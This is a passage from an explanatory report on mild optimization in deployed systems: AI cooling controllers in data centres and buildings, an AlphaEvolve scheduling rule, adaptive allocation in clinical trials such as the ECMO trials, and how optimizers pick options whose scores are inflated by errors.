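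The controller also estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. If it breaks a limit anyway, monitoring software moves the plant smoothly to a neutral state. Conventional control rules serve as a backup, and the operators can take over at any time.

Discarding uncertain actions favours settings similar to ones the system has already tried, which gives some of the protection that a trusted base distribution would. But the controller still takes the highest-ranked remaining action, so it has no equivalent of a quantilizer's guarantee. Its temperature limits also depend on the networks' predictions, which makes them weaker than limits proved from a physical model.

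### What the narrow range cost

Gamble and Gao say they accepted smaller savings to keep the controller within a narrower operating range than they could have allowed. Energy savings per unit of cooling still rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. They attribute the increase to training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million. They describe widening the operating range as a future step, so by their account it did not contribute to the increase.

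The data may not have caused all of the increase. Gamble and Gao's graph shows average performance over the previous twelve months. If the early averages included months before the controller took over, a constant saving of 30% would have appeared as 7.5% after three months and 22.5% after nine, rising as those earlier months dropped out. Gamble and Gao do not explain how they calculated the early points.

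They also give no figure for the savings they gave up. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports savings of around 40% from the earlier recommendations, which suggests a loss of about ten percentage points. The comparison is rough because the two figures may refer to different sites and baselines.

If a site's cooling would draw 10 MW under the old rules, ten percentage points would be 1 MW, or 8,760 MWh a year. At $50 per MWh, close to PJM's average price in 2025, that would cost $438,000 a year. If an overheated site would cost Google $10 million, the narrow range would pay for itself by preventing one such failure every 23 years. That seems reasonable for a controller that has run for only a few months, but would be harder to justify after many years of safe operation.

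Starting with narrow limits and widening them later makes most of this loss temporary. NESO is lowering its inertia minimum in stages for the same reason. Each stage provides evidence about conditions slightly beyond the previous limits, while the operator can still return to them. Gradual widening works best for problems that appear quickly. A few months at a wider setting would reveal unstable temperatures, but might not reveal that the pumps were wearing out early.

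Google does not appear to have published results from the wider limits it planned. Outside researchers disagree about how to classify the system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions, because no public primary source rules out ordinary predictive control. The distinction matters little for safety, since either kind of controller would choose the action with the best predicted result.

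### Trials in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence about savings because the researchers compared their controller with an alternative on the same equipment. They worked with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls, and used an algorithm similar to the one in Google's data centres. They tested it at a plant that cooled several university buildings and at a site with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

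At each site, the AI controller and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers left out the first two hours after each handover so one controller's decisions would not affect the other's results. They compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI controller used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use building. Trane had tuned its controller beforehand, so the savings over an ordinary plant might be larger.

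Savings at one site grew during the trial, as they had at Google. Luo and colleagues suggest that the cause could be more data, software fixes or autumn weather that left more room for improvement, but they could not separate these effects. The same explanations could apply to the increase Gamble and Gao reported.

The percentage savings were largest when the weather was cool and the load was low. On hot days with a high load, the equipment was already running close to its capacity, which left the controller fewer useful choices. An operator could therefore go back to the old rules in the hottest hours, when a cooling failure would do the most harm, and lose only the smallest percentage savings. (Energy use is also highest then, so the loss in kilowatt-hours might not be small.)

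Every five minutes, the controller generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, and ten neural networks predicted the results of each. It rejected a combination if the average prediction plus one standard deviation exceeded a limit. With a limit of 45°F on the water temperature, for example, an average prediction of 44.4°F would pass if the standard deviation was 0.4°F, but not if it was 0.8°F. This safety margin grows with the networks' disagreement, so the controller gives up savings mainly where its predictions are uncertain.

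About 5% of the time, the controller instead favoured promising actions whose effects it predicted with less certainty, to learn from them, though it still had to stay within the limits. This exploration turned out to be necessary. The rule-based controller had produced about ten times as much data, but its settings hardly varied, and networks trained on that data tended to make predictions that didn't depend on the settings. The researchers eventually trained the networks only on data from days when the AI controller was running.

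That is a problem for mild optimization too, because the rule-based controller is deterministic and so, as a base distribution, offers only one action in each situation. A quantilizer drawing from it would copy the old controller at every value of q and save no energy. The AI controller's own experiments could provide a more varied base, but they are not established practice. Separate draws every five minutes would also mean 288 draws a day, six times as many as in the earlier grid controller example, where the guarantee was already useless.

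### Limits that managers could not list

The controller had to respect 59 limits on its settings and 24 on the resulting measurements, such as temperatures and flow rates. Luo and colleagues found that building managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, but could not write down every limit in advance. The managers had never needed to state their requirements mathematically.

Many of the errors the researchers found made the limits too strict. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left no permitted action, so the AI controller returned the plant to the old rules. In other cases, the old controller took actions that the AI controller was not allowed to take. The researchers and Trane then relaxed the limits. With these adjustments, the AI controller broke the limits on measurements about as often as the old one did.

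These findings probably understate the danger of missing limits, because people notice a missing limit only after it has led to visible harm. They soon notice a limit that is too strict, since the controller stops or saves less energy. One rule, for example, stopped the chillers, which cool the water, from switching on and off more than once every two hours. If nobody had thought of it, a controller that optimized only energy use would have had no reason to avoid frequent switching.

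A faulty sensor can weaken a correctly stated limit. In one case, the water supplied to the building had to stay at or below 45°F, as measured by a master sensor. A sensor inside the chiller read 2°F higher, so the AI controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the master reading to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as a successful correction for poor calibration, which it was if the master sensor was accurate. But if the master sensor read 2°F too low, the water was really at 47°F, and every check that used this sensor would have passed. A chiller setting of 45°F would then have kept the water within the limit.

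The controllers' objective also leaves out water. Google says that water cooling can reduce a data centre's energy use by about 10% compared with air cooling. A controller that could choose between the two and minimised only energy use would tend to choose water, even during a local shortage. Google makes this choice when it plans a site, and says it uses air cooling or recycled water where the local source is at high risk. This policy protects neighbours better than choosing at random among low-energy settings, because most of those settings might use a lot of water.

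### A scheduling rule short enough to read

Google's data centres use a system called Borg to assign each computing job to a machine. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processors are still idle, and Google cannot use those processors for new jobs until some memory becomes free. Better assignments leave less capacity unusable.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduces the system that found a better rule. AlphaEvolve uses large language models to write many versions of a program. Automated tests score each version, and the system uses the most promising ones as starting points for further changes. For Borg, it began with Google's existing rule and produced this one:

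```
c = processor capacity the job needs ÷ processor capacity free
m = memory the job needs ÷ memory free

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)
```

Borg favours the machine with the highest score, though it also takes other objectives into account. The last two terms add up to 2 when the job would take the same share of the free processors as of the free memory, and to more than 2 otherwise. The rule therefore favours machines that the job would fill evenly. The table shows the scores for a job that needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory.

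| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 processors, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 20 processors, 10 GB | 0.1 | 0.8 | −9.0 |
| 20 processors, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

The second machine scores worst because the job would leave it with 18 free processors and only 2 GB of memory.

Google tested the rule in a simulator of its data centres, using recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen during the search. It then adopted the rule in all its data centres, and measurements there confirmed the simulated results. By May 2025, the rule had been in use for over a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Google reported this figure itself, but it has little reason to keep using a rule that wastes its machines.

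For every 100,000 machines, a 0.7% improvement is equivalent to adding 700 machines. A milder search that found only half the improvement would give up the equivalent of 350 machines for as long as the rule stayed in use.

### Inspecting the result of a hard search

A quantilizer is most useful when nobody can examine an option well enough to find its flaws. A short formula like this one is much easier to examine, and engineers can look for problems before they use it. It uses only four numbers, so it cannot treat a job differently because of who submitted it. When the shares are equal, it favours emptier machines, which might leave fewer completely empty machines for very large jobs. As published, it would also divide by zero if a job needed no memory.

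Inspection can also keep the full benefit of the search. Suppose a hard search produces a flawed rule half the time, and reviewers catch nine out of ten flawed rules without rejecting any sound ones. If the company repeats the search after every rejection, about 9% of the rules it adopts will be flawed. A second, equally good independent review would reduce this to about 1%. The company pays for the reviews once, whereas a milder search would reduce performance every day.

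The reviews must be able to find flaws that the score missed. If the simulator ignores network traffic, running it on new workloads will not reveal that a rule overloads the network. Someone has to notice the omission when reading the rule, or measure the traffic during a gradual rollout.

As another safeguard, Borg decides which machines can run a job before the rule ranks them, so a bad ranking can waste capacity but cannot send a job to a machine without enough memory.

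The cooling controller is much harder to inspect. In the commercial trials, its decisions came from ten neural networks, which the researchers retrained daily. They tested whether the networks responded sensibly to changes in the settings, such as running fewer chillers, but nobody could read the networks and predict all their decisions. A controller like this makes about 105,000 decisions a year, too many for people to approve one at a time.

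People can still learn simple rules from it. Operators learned from Google's earlier system to spread the cooling load over more equipment, and the later system learned to produce colder water in winter. In the commercial trials, the controller saved energy by running the cooling towers harder so that the chillers could work less. Engineers could add such practices to the conventional rules after checking how they affect wear and water use. This would probably keep only part of the savings, because the best settings depend on the weather, the load and the equipment in use.

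Google now uses AlphaEvolve much more widely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) calls the system a core component of the company's infrastructure and says it reduced the extra data written by Spanner, Google's database system, by 20%. The update gives no new figure for job scheduling, and Google Cloud still gives 0.7%.

Some of the newer products are harder to inspect than the scheduling rule. Google put one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs into its next generation of AI chips, even though its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called the design counterintuitive. Engineers can verify that a circuit's outputs are right without finding its design intuitive. AlphaEvolve also improved a neural network that predicts how to run a power grid, raising the share of its solutions that satisfied the grid's constraints from 14% to over 88%. The rest still failed, so an operator would have to check every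 solution.

In July 2026, Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers. Customers supply the starting algorithm and decide how to score the alternatives (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available*). A customer without a good simulator or experienced reviewers could get a high-scoring program with flaws that Google's own engineers would have caught.

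### How bad a failure could be

Overheating is the worst failure that the cooling controller's limits cover. It could shut down servers and interrupt services for many customers, but temperature sensors should detect it within minutes, so the backup rules have a good chance of preventing a shutdown. Failures that the limits don't cover can take much longer to appear. The table gives rough estimates for both systems.

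| Failure | When it would show | Whether operators could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling water becomes too warm | Within minutes | Yes, if the backup rules act in time |
| A sensor hides water that is too warm | Perhaps not until recalibration | The setting, but not any harm already done |
| Chillers or pumps wear out early | After months or years | Only by repairing or replacing them |
| Borg strands more capacity | Within days | Yes, by restoring the old rule |
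| Borg's placements make an outage worse | At the next outage | The rule, but not the outage |

Google would pay for any early wear caused by its cooling and for much of the damage from a shutdown. In the mixed-use building, the owner might receive the savings while tenants or patients put up with warmer rooms. The owner would then have less reason than Google to keep a margin, unless the tenants' contracts set limits on temperature.

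The expected cost of unnoticed wear could still matter to Google. If the controller cut the hypothetical site's cooling electricity by 30%, it would save $1.3 million a year. Wear that shortened the life of $20 million of equipment from 20 years to 15 would cost about $330,000 a year, a quarter of those savings, without triggering any safety check. Adding an estimate of wear to the objective would address this directly, and regular equipment inspections would show whether the estimate was right.

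## Allocating patients and setting sample sizes in drug trials

A clinical trial compares treatments by giving them to different patients and counting how many do well. Most trials assign the treatments at random, so that doctors can't steer the healthiest patients towards one of them. The participants who get the worse treatment bear much of the burden of the comparison, while later patients get most of the benefit.

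Trial designers want participants to do as well as possible. They also want a good chance of detecting a real difference between the treatments (power) and a small chance of declaring a difference that doesn't exist (a false positive). And they want to enroll few patients, because recruitment is slow and expensive.

Giving trial patients the better treatment conflicts with finding out which treatment is better. In *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015) consider a 148-patient trial comparing an old treatment that works for 30% of patients with a new one that works for 50%. With half of the patients on each treatment, the trial has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference and about a 5% chance of a false positive. Halving the trial to 74 patients would lower the chance of detecting the difference to about 56%. Moving patients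 to the treatment that seems to be working better would help those patients but leave fewer on the other treatment for comparison.

### The ECMO trials

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) pumps a patient's blood through a machine that adds oxygen. In 1985, Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomized trial of ECMO in critically ill newborns. Pawel and Held (2025), in *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization*, recount that the investigators already believed infants were much more likely to die on the conventional treatment. They therefore chose an allocation rule that favours whichever treatment is doing better.

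The rule, randomized play-the-winner, works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. For each infant, the investigators draw a ball, give the treatment it stands for and return the ball to the urn. If the infant survives, they add another ball for the same treatment. In some versions, they add a ball for the other treatment if the infant dies.

The first infant received ECMO and survived, and the second received the conventional treatment and died. The next ten all received ECMO and survived. For the last infant, the chance of drawing ECMO was about 92%. Pawel and Held put the probability of this sequence of treatments at 2.8%, which is the result if deaths add no balls. If deaths do add balls, the probability is 3.8%.

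All eleven infants given ECMO survived, but only one infant received the conventional treatment. If the choice of treatment made no difference and one of the twelve infants was going to die anyway, there was a 1 in 12 chance that it would be the one treated conventionally. That infant might also have been sicker than the others. Pawel and Held show how much the conclusion depends on beliefs held before the trial. If ECMO is assumed to be either better or worse than the conventional treatment, the data make it 99% likely to be better. If there is initially a 50% chance that the two are equally good, the probability that ECMO is better is only 86%.

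Investigators in Boston reported a second trial in 1989. They randomized infants equally between ECMO and conventional treatment until four had died on one treatment, then gave all later infants the more successful one. According to the review *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease*, 28 of the 29 infants on ECMO survived, compared with 6 of the 10 on conventional treatment. *Pediatric ECMO Research* notes that both trials caused controversy over how they randomized infants and obtained consent.

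The UK trial, published in 1996, was much larger. It compared referral to a specialist ECMO centre with continued conventional care. In the ECMO arm, 30 of 93 infants died, against 54 of 92 in the conventional arm. The trial finally gave strong evidence from a large comparison group, but about 24 fewer infants in the conventional arm would have died at the ECMO arm's death rate.

Not all of those deaths can fairly be blamed on the 1985 allocation rule, since British doctors might have wanted their own trial whatever the first one found. But the rule protected the trial's participants so strongly that the trial could not settle the question for anyone else. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that, largely because of this controversy, few trials in the following 20 years adjusted their allocation to results. More recent trials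 have done so, including I-SPY 2 in breast cancer and REMAP-CAP, which tested treatments for pneumonia and later COVID-19.

### Allocation as a bandit problem

Mathematicians describe the choice between treatments as a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds. Each treatment is an arm and each patient is one play. For each treatment, let s be the number of successes so far plus one, and f the number of failures plus one. Adding one to each represents a starting belief that every success rate is equally likely. The estimated chance that the treatment will work for the next patient is then p = s/(s + f).

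The best allocation maximizes the expected number of successes among all the remaining patients. If V is that number, then:

```
V(now) = the highest value, over all treatments, of
           p · [1 + V(after a success)]
           + (1 − p) · V(after a failure)

V = 0 when no patients remain
```

A computer solves this backwards from the last patient. Suppose the old treatment is known to work 55% of the time and nobody has tried the new one, so its estimated success rate is 50%. If only one patient remains, the old treatment is the better choice. If two remain, giving both the old treatment produces 1.10 expected successes. Giving the first patient the new treatment produces 0.5 expected successes from that patient. If it works, its estimated success rate rises to two thirds and the second patient gets it too. If it fails, the second patient gets the old one. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667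 + 0.5 × 0.55, or about 1.11, so trying the new treatment first is slightly better.

With several treatments and many patients, this calculation becomes very large. In 1974, John Gittins and David Jones proved that a much simpler rule is optimal if the supply of patients never ends and each patient counts slightly less than the one before. The rule gives each treatment a score, now called the Gittins index, and the next patient gets the highest-scoring treatment. A treatment's index is the success rate a fully understood alternative would need to be equally attractive.

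Villar and colleagues calculate an index of 0.87 for an untried treatment when each patient counts 1% less than the last. A treatment that has worked for one of three patients gets 0.673, and one that has worked for five of ten gets 0.650. Between these last two, the rule therefore picks the treatment with the poorer record, because trying it again would provide more information. In *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015) study milder versions of the bandit problem, in which any arm above a threshold is good enough.

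### What the Gittins rule does to power

Villar and colleagues simulated the 148-patient trial 10,000 times with each of several allocation rules. The table shows their results for success rates of 30% and 50%.

| Rule | Patients on the better treatment | Expected successes | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomization | 50% | 59.2 | 81% |
| Thompson sampling, softened | 69% | 64.9 | 80% |
| Gittins index with random variation | 71% | 65.5 | 79% |
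| Highest estimated success rate | 78% | 67.8 | 23% |
| Gittins index | 86% | 70.2 | 36% |

Thompson sampling assigns each treatment with the probability that it is the best one, according to the data so far. A softened version stays close to equal randomization at first and later more strongly favours the treatment that appears best.

The Gittins rule produces 11 more successes than equal randomization, and no rule could average more than 74 successes. But on average it assigns only 19 patients to the worse treatment, too few for a reliable comparison. It also biases the results, because a treatment that does badly at first by chance receives no more patients, so its low estimated success rate is never corrected.

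Softened Thompson sampling gets about half of the extra successes and loses hardly any power. The comparison slightly overstates its power, because its false-positive rate was 6.6%, against 5.2% for equal randomization. Even so, most of the Gittins rule's loss of power seems to come from gaining the last few successes.

Whether those successes are worth it depends on how many people will need the treatment later. Suppose doctors adopt the new treatment only if the trial detects the difference. Adopting it raises each later patient's chance of success by 20 percentage points. The Gittins rule lowers the chance of detection by 44.5 points, so it lowers each later patient's chance of success by 0.2 × 0.445 = 0.089. It produces 11 more successes than equal randomization within the trial, so it does more good overall only if there are fewer than about 125 later patients.

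The same calculation for softened Thompson sampling gives a break-even point of roughly 2,000 later patients, though simulation error makes that number very uncertain. Common diseases have far more patients than that, but a trial for a rare disease may include a large share of everyone who has it, which makes the case for treating participants well much stronger.

With more than two treatments, a trial can protect the comparison while giving up fewer successes. Villar and colleagues also simulated a trial of three new treatments and a control, with 423 patients. Equal randomization produced 148 successes and 81% power, while the Gittins rule produced 198 successes and 43% power. They then reserved one patient in four for the control and used the Gittins rule to allocate the rest among the new treatments. This produced 182 successes and 93% power, better than equal randomization on both measures.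 This design limits optimization only in the control arm, where the comparison needs patients.

Designers can also include power in the objective from the start. One rule that Robertson and colleagues describe minimizes the expected number of failures while keeping power fixed. If p₀ and p₁ are the success rates of the old and new treatments, the share of patients who get the new one is:

```
√p₁ / (√p₀ + √p₁)
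```

If two treatments have success rates of 30% and 50%, assigning 56% of patients to the better one in a trial of 148 gives about two more successes than equal randomization, with almost no loss of power. The true rates are unknown at the start, so the trial has to estimate them as it goes.

### Caps on allocation probabilities

Another way to optimize less strongly is to keep the probability of assigning any treatment from getting too high or too low. In *A Bayesian adaptive design for clinical trials in rare diseases*, Williamson, Jacko and colleagues (2016) start from the exact solution to the two-treatment bandit problem. They then change the rule so that each patient has a 90% chance of getting the treatment that is optimal under that solution and a 10% chance of getting the other.

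This is a quantilizer whose base distribution is equal randomization, which gives each treatment a 50% probability. With q = 5/9, it can raise the preferred treatment's probability to at most 0.5 ÷ (5/9), or 90%, leaving 10% for the other. If hidden harms, such as an unnoticed side effect, add up over patients, their expected total is at most 1/q = 1.8 times the total under equal randomization.

That guarantee is almost worthless here, because giving everyone the same treatment could at most double the harm. The cap's main advantage is that the trial keeps collecting information about the less favoured treatment.

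Williamson and colleagues also penalize any allocation that leaves either treatment with less than 15% of the patients. In simulations with 75 patients, where one treatment worked half the time, the exact bandit solution had less than 30% power however well the other treatment worked. The capped design with a minimum per treatment came much closer to equal randomization. The largest error in the estimated difference between the treatments, averaged over many trials, was about 20 percentage points with the exact solution and 1.4 with the capped design.

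In return, the share of patients on the better treatment fell by at most about 10 percentage points. The drop was largest when the two success rates differed most, by 40 points. In a trial of 75 patients, that means seven or eight more patients on the worse treatment and about three fewer successes. The share on the better treatment was still up to 35 percentage points higher than under equal randomization.

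However, the program tends to meet the minimum near the end of the trial, so some of the last patients get a treatment that already looks worse. Allocating the first few patients equally would avoid part of this problem, because nobody knows at that point which treatment is better.

Pawel and Held propose a smoother way to restrain Thompson sampling. They add the possibility that the treatments are equally good, and give the next patient the new one with probability P(new is better) + P(equally good)/2. If there is a 20% chance that the new treatment is better, a 30% chance that it is worse and a 50% chance that they are equal, the patient has a 45% chance of getting it. In most of their simulations, a strong version of this method performed much like Thompson sampling with caps at 10% and 90% and extra softening. Both had fewer false positives and less bias than ordinary Thompson sampling.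 They also produced fewer successes, though still more than equal randomization in most cases.

A better statistical test can recover some of the power lost to adaptive allocation. In an example from *Operationalizing Allocation Probability Tests* (2026), equal randomization had 87.2% power. A tuned adaptive rule put 80% of patients on the right treatment but had only 75.4% power with a conventional test. A test based on the allocation probabilities raised this to 86.6%. An untuned rule put 86% of patients on the right treatment but had only 73.2% power, even with the new test. Under that test, the milder, tuned rule had 13 percentage points more power than the untuned one, while the share of patients on the right treatment was six points lower.

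### When the patients change

Adaptive allocation can also go wrong because it is based on a model in which a treatment's success rate stays constant. During a long trial or an epidemic, ordinary care may improve or later patients may be less ill. Suppose two treatments are equally good but one does better early on by chance. An adaptive rule then gives that treatment to more of the later patients, who would do better on either treatment, so it ends up looking superior.

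Robertson and colleagues report simulations of this effect in a trial of 100 patients. When the success rate rose by 24 percentage points during the trial, a rule designed to maximize patient benefit had a false-positive rate of almost 25%, compared with 5% when there was no trend. The rate for a version of Thompson sampling rose from about 9% to almost 15%. The rate for the square-root rule, which departs only slightly from equal allocation, stayed just above 5% throughout.

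A change that large is probably unusual, and analysts can correct for it. One correction holds the patients' results fixed and reruns the allocation rule thousands of times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. This protects against unknown trends but often reduces statistical power. Milder allocation makes the problem smaller, even if nobody has thought to check for a trend. This protection against model errors that the designers haven't identified is the best argument for mild optimization in trials.

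An adaptive rule can also favour the worse treatment by chance. In another of the review's simulations, with 200 patients and success rates of 25% and 35%, Thompson sampling had a 14% chance of putting over 20 more patients on the worse treatment than on the better one, compared with 7% for an independent coin toss for each patient. Thompson sampling still produced more successes on average, 65 against 60, but in some trials participants would have been better off with a coin toss.

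### Choosing how many patients to recruit

In early cancer trials, investigators often give every participant the new drug and test only whether enough of them respond to justify a larger trial. In 1989, the statistician Richard Simon published two-stage designs for such trials. Investigators treat a first group and stop if too few patients respond. Otherwise, they treat a second group and count the responses in both.

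Suppose investigators would consider a drug useless if 10% of patients responded to it and promising if 30% did. They want at most a 5% chance of passing a useless drug and at least an 80% chance of passing a promising one. Many designs meet both limits. Among them, Simon's "optimal" design has the lowest expected number of patients if the drug is useless, and his "minimax" design has the lowest maximum number. Later statisticians called a design "admissible" if it minimizes some weighted average of these two numbers.

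| | Optimal | Admissible | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop early if responses are at most | 1 of 10 | 1 of 12 | 1 of 15 |
| Pass the drug if responses are at least | 6 of 29 | 6 of 26 | 6 of 25 |
| Expected patients, useless drug | 15.0 | 16.8 | 19.5 |
| Expected patients, promising drug | 26.2 | 24.8 | 24.6 |
| Maximum patients | 29 | 26 | 25 |

The admissible design in the table is best if the expected and maximum numbers of patients matter equally. When the drug is useless, it needs 1.8 more patients on average than the optimal design, but its maximum is three patients lower. Its maximum is one patient higher than the minimax design's, but it needs 2.7 fewer patients on average when the drug is useless.

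Choosing the admissible design fully optimizes a different objective, so it is not mild optimization. But it shows that a trial may lose little by giving up the best score on one measure. Insisting on the minimax design would expose almost three more patients to a useless drug, on average, to reduce the trial's maximum size by one patient.

An error in the assumed response rate can matter much more than the choice among these designs. Suppose 15% of these patients, not 10%, would respond to existing treatment, so a new drug with a 15% response rate offers no improvement. The admissible design would pass that drug about 17% of the time, compared with 3.6% for a drug with a 10% response rate. To allow for such an error, the investigators could require seven responses instead of six. This would reduce the 17% to 8%, but it would also reduce the chance of passing a promising drug from 80% to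 69%. Randomizing some patients to the existing treatment would test the assumption directly, though it would require a larger trial.

### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration allows adaptive trials, including ones that change how they allocate patients in response to results. In its 2019 guidance, the agency asks drug companies to plan the adaptations in advance, limit the chance of a false conclusion and estimate the drug's effect reliably. Companies also have to restrict access to interim results, since doctors who know which treatment is winning might choose patients differently.

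Companies can use simulations to show that a complicated design keeps false positives within the limit. Robertson and colleagues point out that these simulations give no guarantee for conditions that nobody simulated. A company might leave out a trend in the patients' health, for example. Any verified bound that depends on a model has the same weakness.

In June 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, published E20, a draft guideline on adaptive designs. It applies similar principles to confirmatory trials, the late-stage trials that support an application for approval. In January 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with a stated prior belief about the treatment. Companies have to justify that belief because it can affect the result. In the ECMO trial,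 changing the prior belief lowered the probability that ECMO was better from 99% to 86%.

The FDA has also asked for advice on a pilot programme for using AI to optimize early-phase trials. The Milken Institute's *Request for Information on AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program*, a 2026 letter to the agency, responds to some of the FDA's questions. The FDA asked how to choose participants for the pilot and how to measure improvements in efficiency, such as shorter times to start a trial, enrol patients and move from the first phase to the second. It also asked about data quality and trust in the AI systems. The programme builds on work with AstraZeneca and Amgen to send safety and other signals to the agency while a trial is still running.

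The letter warns against treating speed as success. It says traditional entry criteria exclude as many as 70–90% of real patients with the condition being studied. An AI system that recruited the same narrow group faster would score well on enrolment time, but the letter argues that this might cause more failures in late-stage trials, or safety problems that appear only after approval. It recommends measuring how well the participants represent the people who have the disease. That would improve the objective, as UPS did for its routes, instead of weakening the search.

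### Which harms the rules cover

Regulation limits some of the harms in a trial closely and leaves others largely to the people who design it.

| Harm | Who bears it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| An ineffective drug appears to work | Later patients | A fixed false-positive rate and a planned analysis |
| Participants suffer visible side effects | Participants | Consent, ethics review and safety monitoring |
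| Participants get the worse treatment | Participants | Ethics review and rules for stopping early, but no general cap on numbers |
| The trial misses an effective drug | Later patients | A power target that the company chooses |
| Rare or delayed side effects go unnoticed | Later patients | Partly, monitoring after approval |
| The drug works differently in excluded groups | Patients in those groups | Partly, entry criteria and later studies |

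An optimizer held to the false-positive limit could still reduce a trial's power, as the Gittins rule does in the 148-patient trial even with a corrected test. A company has a strong reason to prevent this, because it loses money when a trial misses a drug that works. It has less reason to worry about participants on the worse treatment or people the trial excluded. Ethics committees can object to a trial that is too small to answer its question, but they judge each proposal separately.

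Rare side effects are the hardest of these harms to reduce by choosing a milder design. If 300 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. Equal randomization puts fewer patients on a promising new drug than an adaptive rule would, so it exposes fewer of them to the reaction but is also less likely to reveal it. About 30,000 patients must take a drug for a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a reaction that affects one in 10,000, which is why regulators rely on reports from doctors and patients after a drug has gone on sale.

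## Controllers trained on a flawed objective: glucose, epidemics and traffic

According to the map, a delivery firm that draws its routes from the best tenth of a heuristic's tours drives 3.8% further than it would on the shortest tour. But maps and travel times contain errors, and a search for the highest score tends to find options that these errors make look better than they are. Mild optimization may therefore sacrifice less performance than it appears to.

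### How much of the loss is real

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that the option with the highest estimate is worth less than its estimate on average, even if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option expects 0.85 and gets nothing. The effect is smaller but still present when the options really differ. If their true values are 1 apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, but the average disappointment is still 0.54. (The original paper put it much lower, at 0.22, because of an error in a simulation, as Smith and Winkler (2007) explain in their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*.)

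Suppose 1,000 options have true values that follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each option's score is its true value plus an independent error with the same spread. The highest score averages 4.6, but the true value of the option that gets it averages only 2.3. A random pick from the top 10% has an average score of 2.5 and an average true value of 1.2. Picking at random from the top 10% instead of taking the highest scorer therefore lowers the average score by 2.1, but lowers the average true value by only half as much.

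The real share depends on how the spread of the errors compares with the spread of the true values:

```
expected true value = score × (spread of values)²
                      ────────────────────────────────────────
                      (spread of values)² + (spread of errors)²
```

If the errors are spread twice as widely as the true values, only a fifth of any score reflects true value. The best-scoring option then looks worth 7.2 but is worth 1.4, while the pick from the top 10% looks worth 3.9 but is worth 0.8. Choosing from the top 10% therefore loses 0.7 rather than the apparent 3.3. But it still gets only 54% of the value of the best-scoring option, as before. Noisy scores reduce the value of every kind of selection, but they don't make mild selection better than strong selection.

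Errors in the travel times can still change how much a business loses. If they were as large as the real differences between routes, the delivery firm's 3.8% loss would really be about 1.9%. Profit for the carrier that makes 4 on revenue of 100 would then fall by about 11% instead of 23%.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and moves less reliable estimates further. If all the estimates are equally reliable, this lowers expectations without changing the ranking. Otherwise it can change which option is chosen. In the example with a true spread of 1, an option that scores 4 with an error spread of 2 is worth 0.8 on average, while one that scores 3 with an error spread of 0.5 is worth 2.4. The corrected optimizer still maximizes fully, but it picks the second option. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid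 Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that a similar correction outperformed existing methods in tests at Meta, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong.

### When a few scores are wildly wrong

Maximizing works best in these examples because a very high score is still evidence of a good option. It can stop being evidence when the errors have heavier tails than the true values. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. When a score combines a true value with a heavy-tailed error, an extremely high score usually comes from one enormous error.

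Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for a rule that chooses at random among all options above a threshold, as a simple satisficer might. They assume that the errors are independent of the true values. If the errors have light enough tails and the true values have no upper limit, raising the threshold raises the average true value of the chosen options without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values have much lighter tails, that average eventually falls back to the average across all options.

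The table uses the 1,000 options again. In the last column, ten of them also have scores that are too high, by amounts that range from hundreds to millions and are unrelated to the options' true value.

| Choice | True value, ordinary errors | True value, ten extreme errors added |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 2.3 | 0 |
| Random pick from the top 1% | 1.9 | 0 |
| Random pick from the top 5% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
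| Random pick from the top 10% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Random pick from the top 50% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The ten overestimated options rank highest and fill the top 1%. A pick from the top 10% avoids them nine times out of ten and does only slightly worse than it would with ordinary errors. A quantilizer therefore beats full optimization here, as long as q is well above the share of wildly overestimated options. A satisficer with a very high threshold does as badly as the maximizer.

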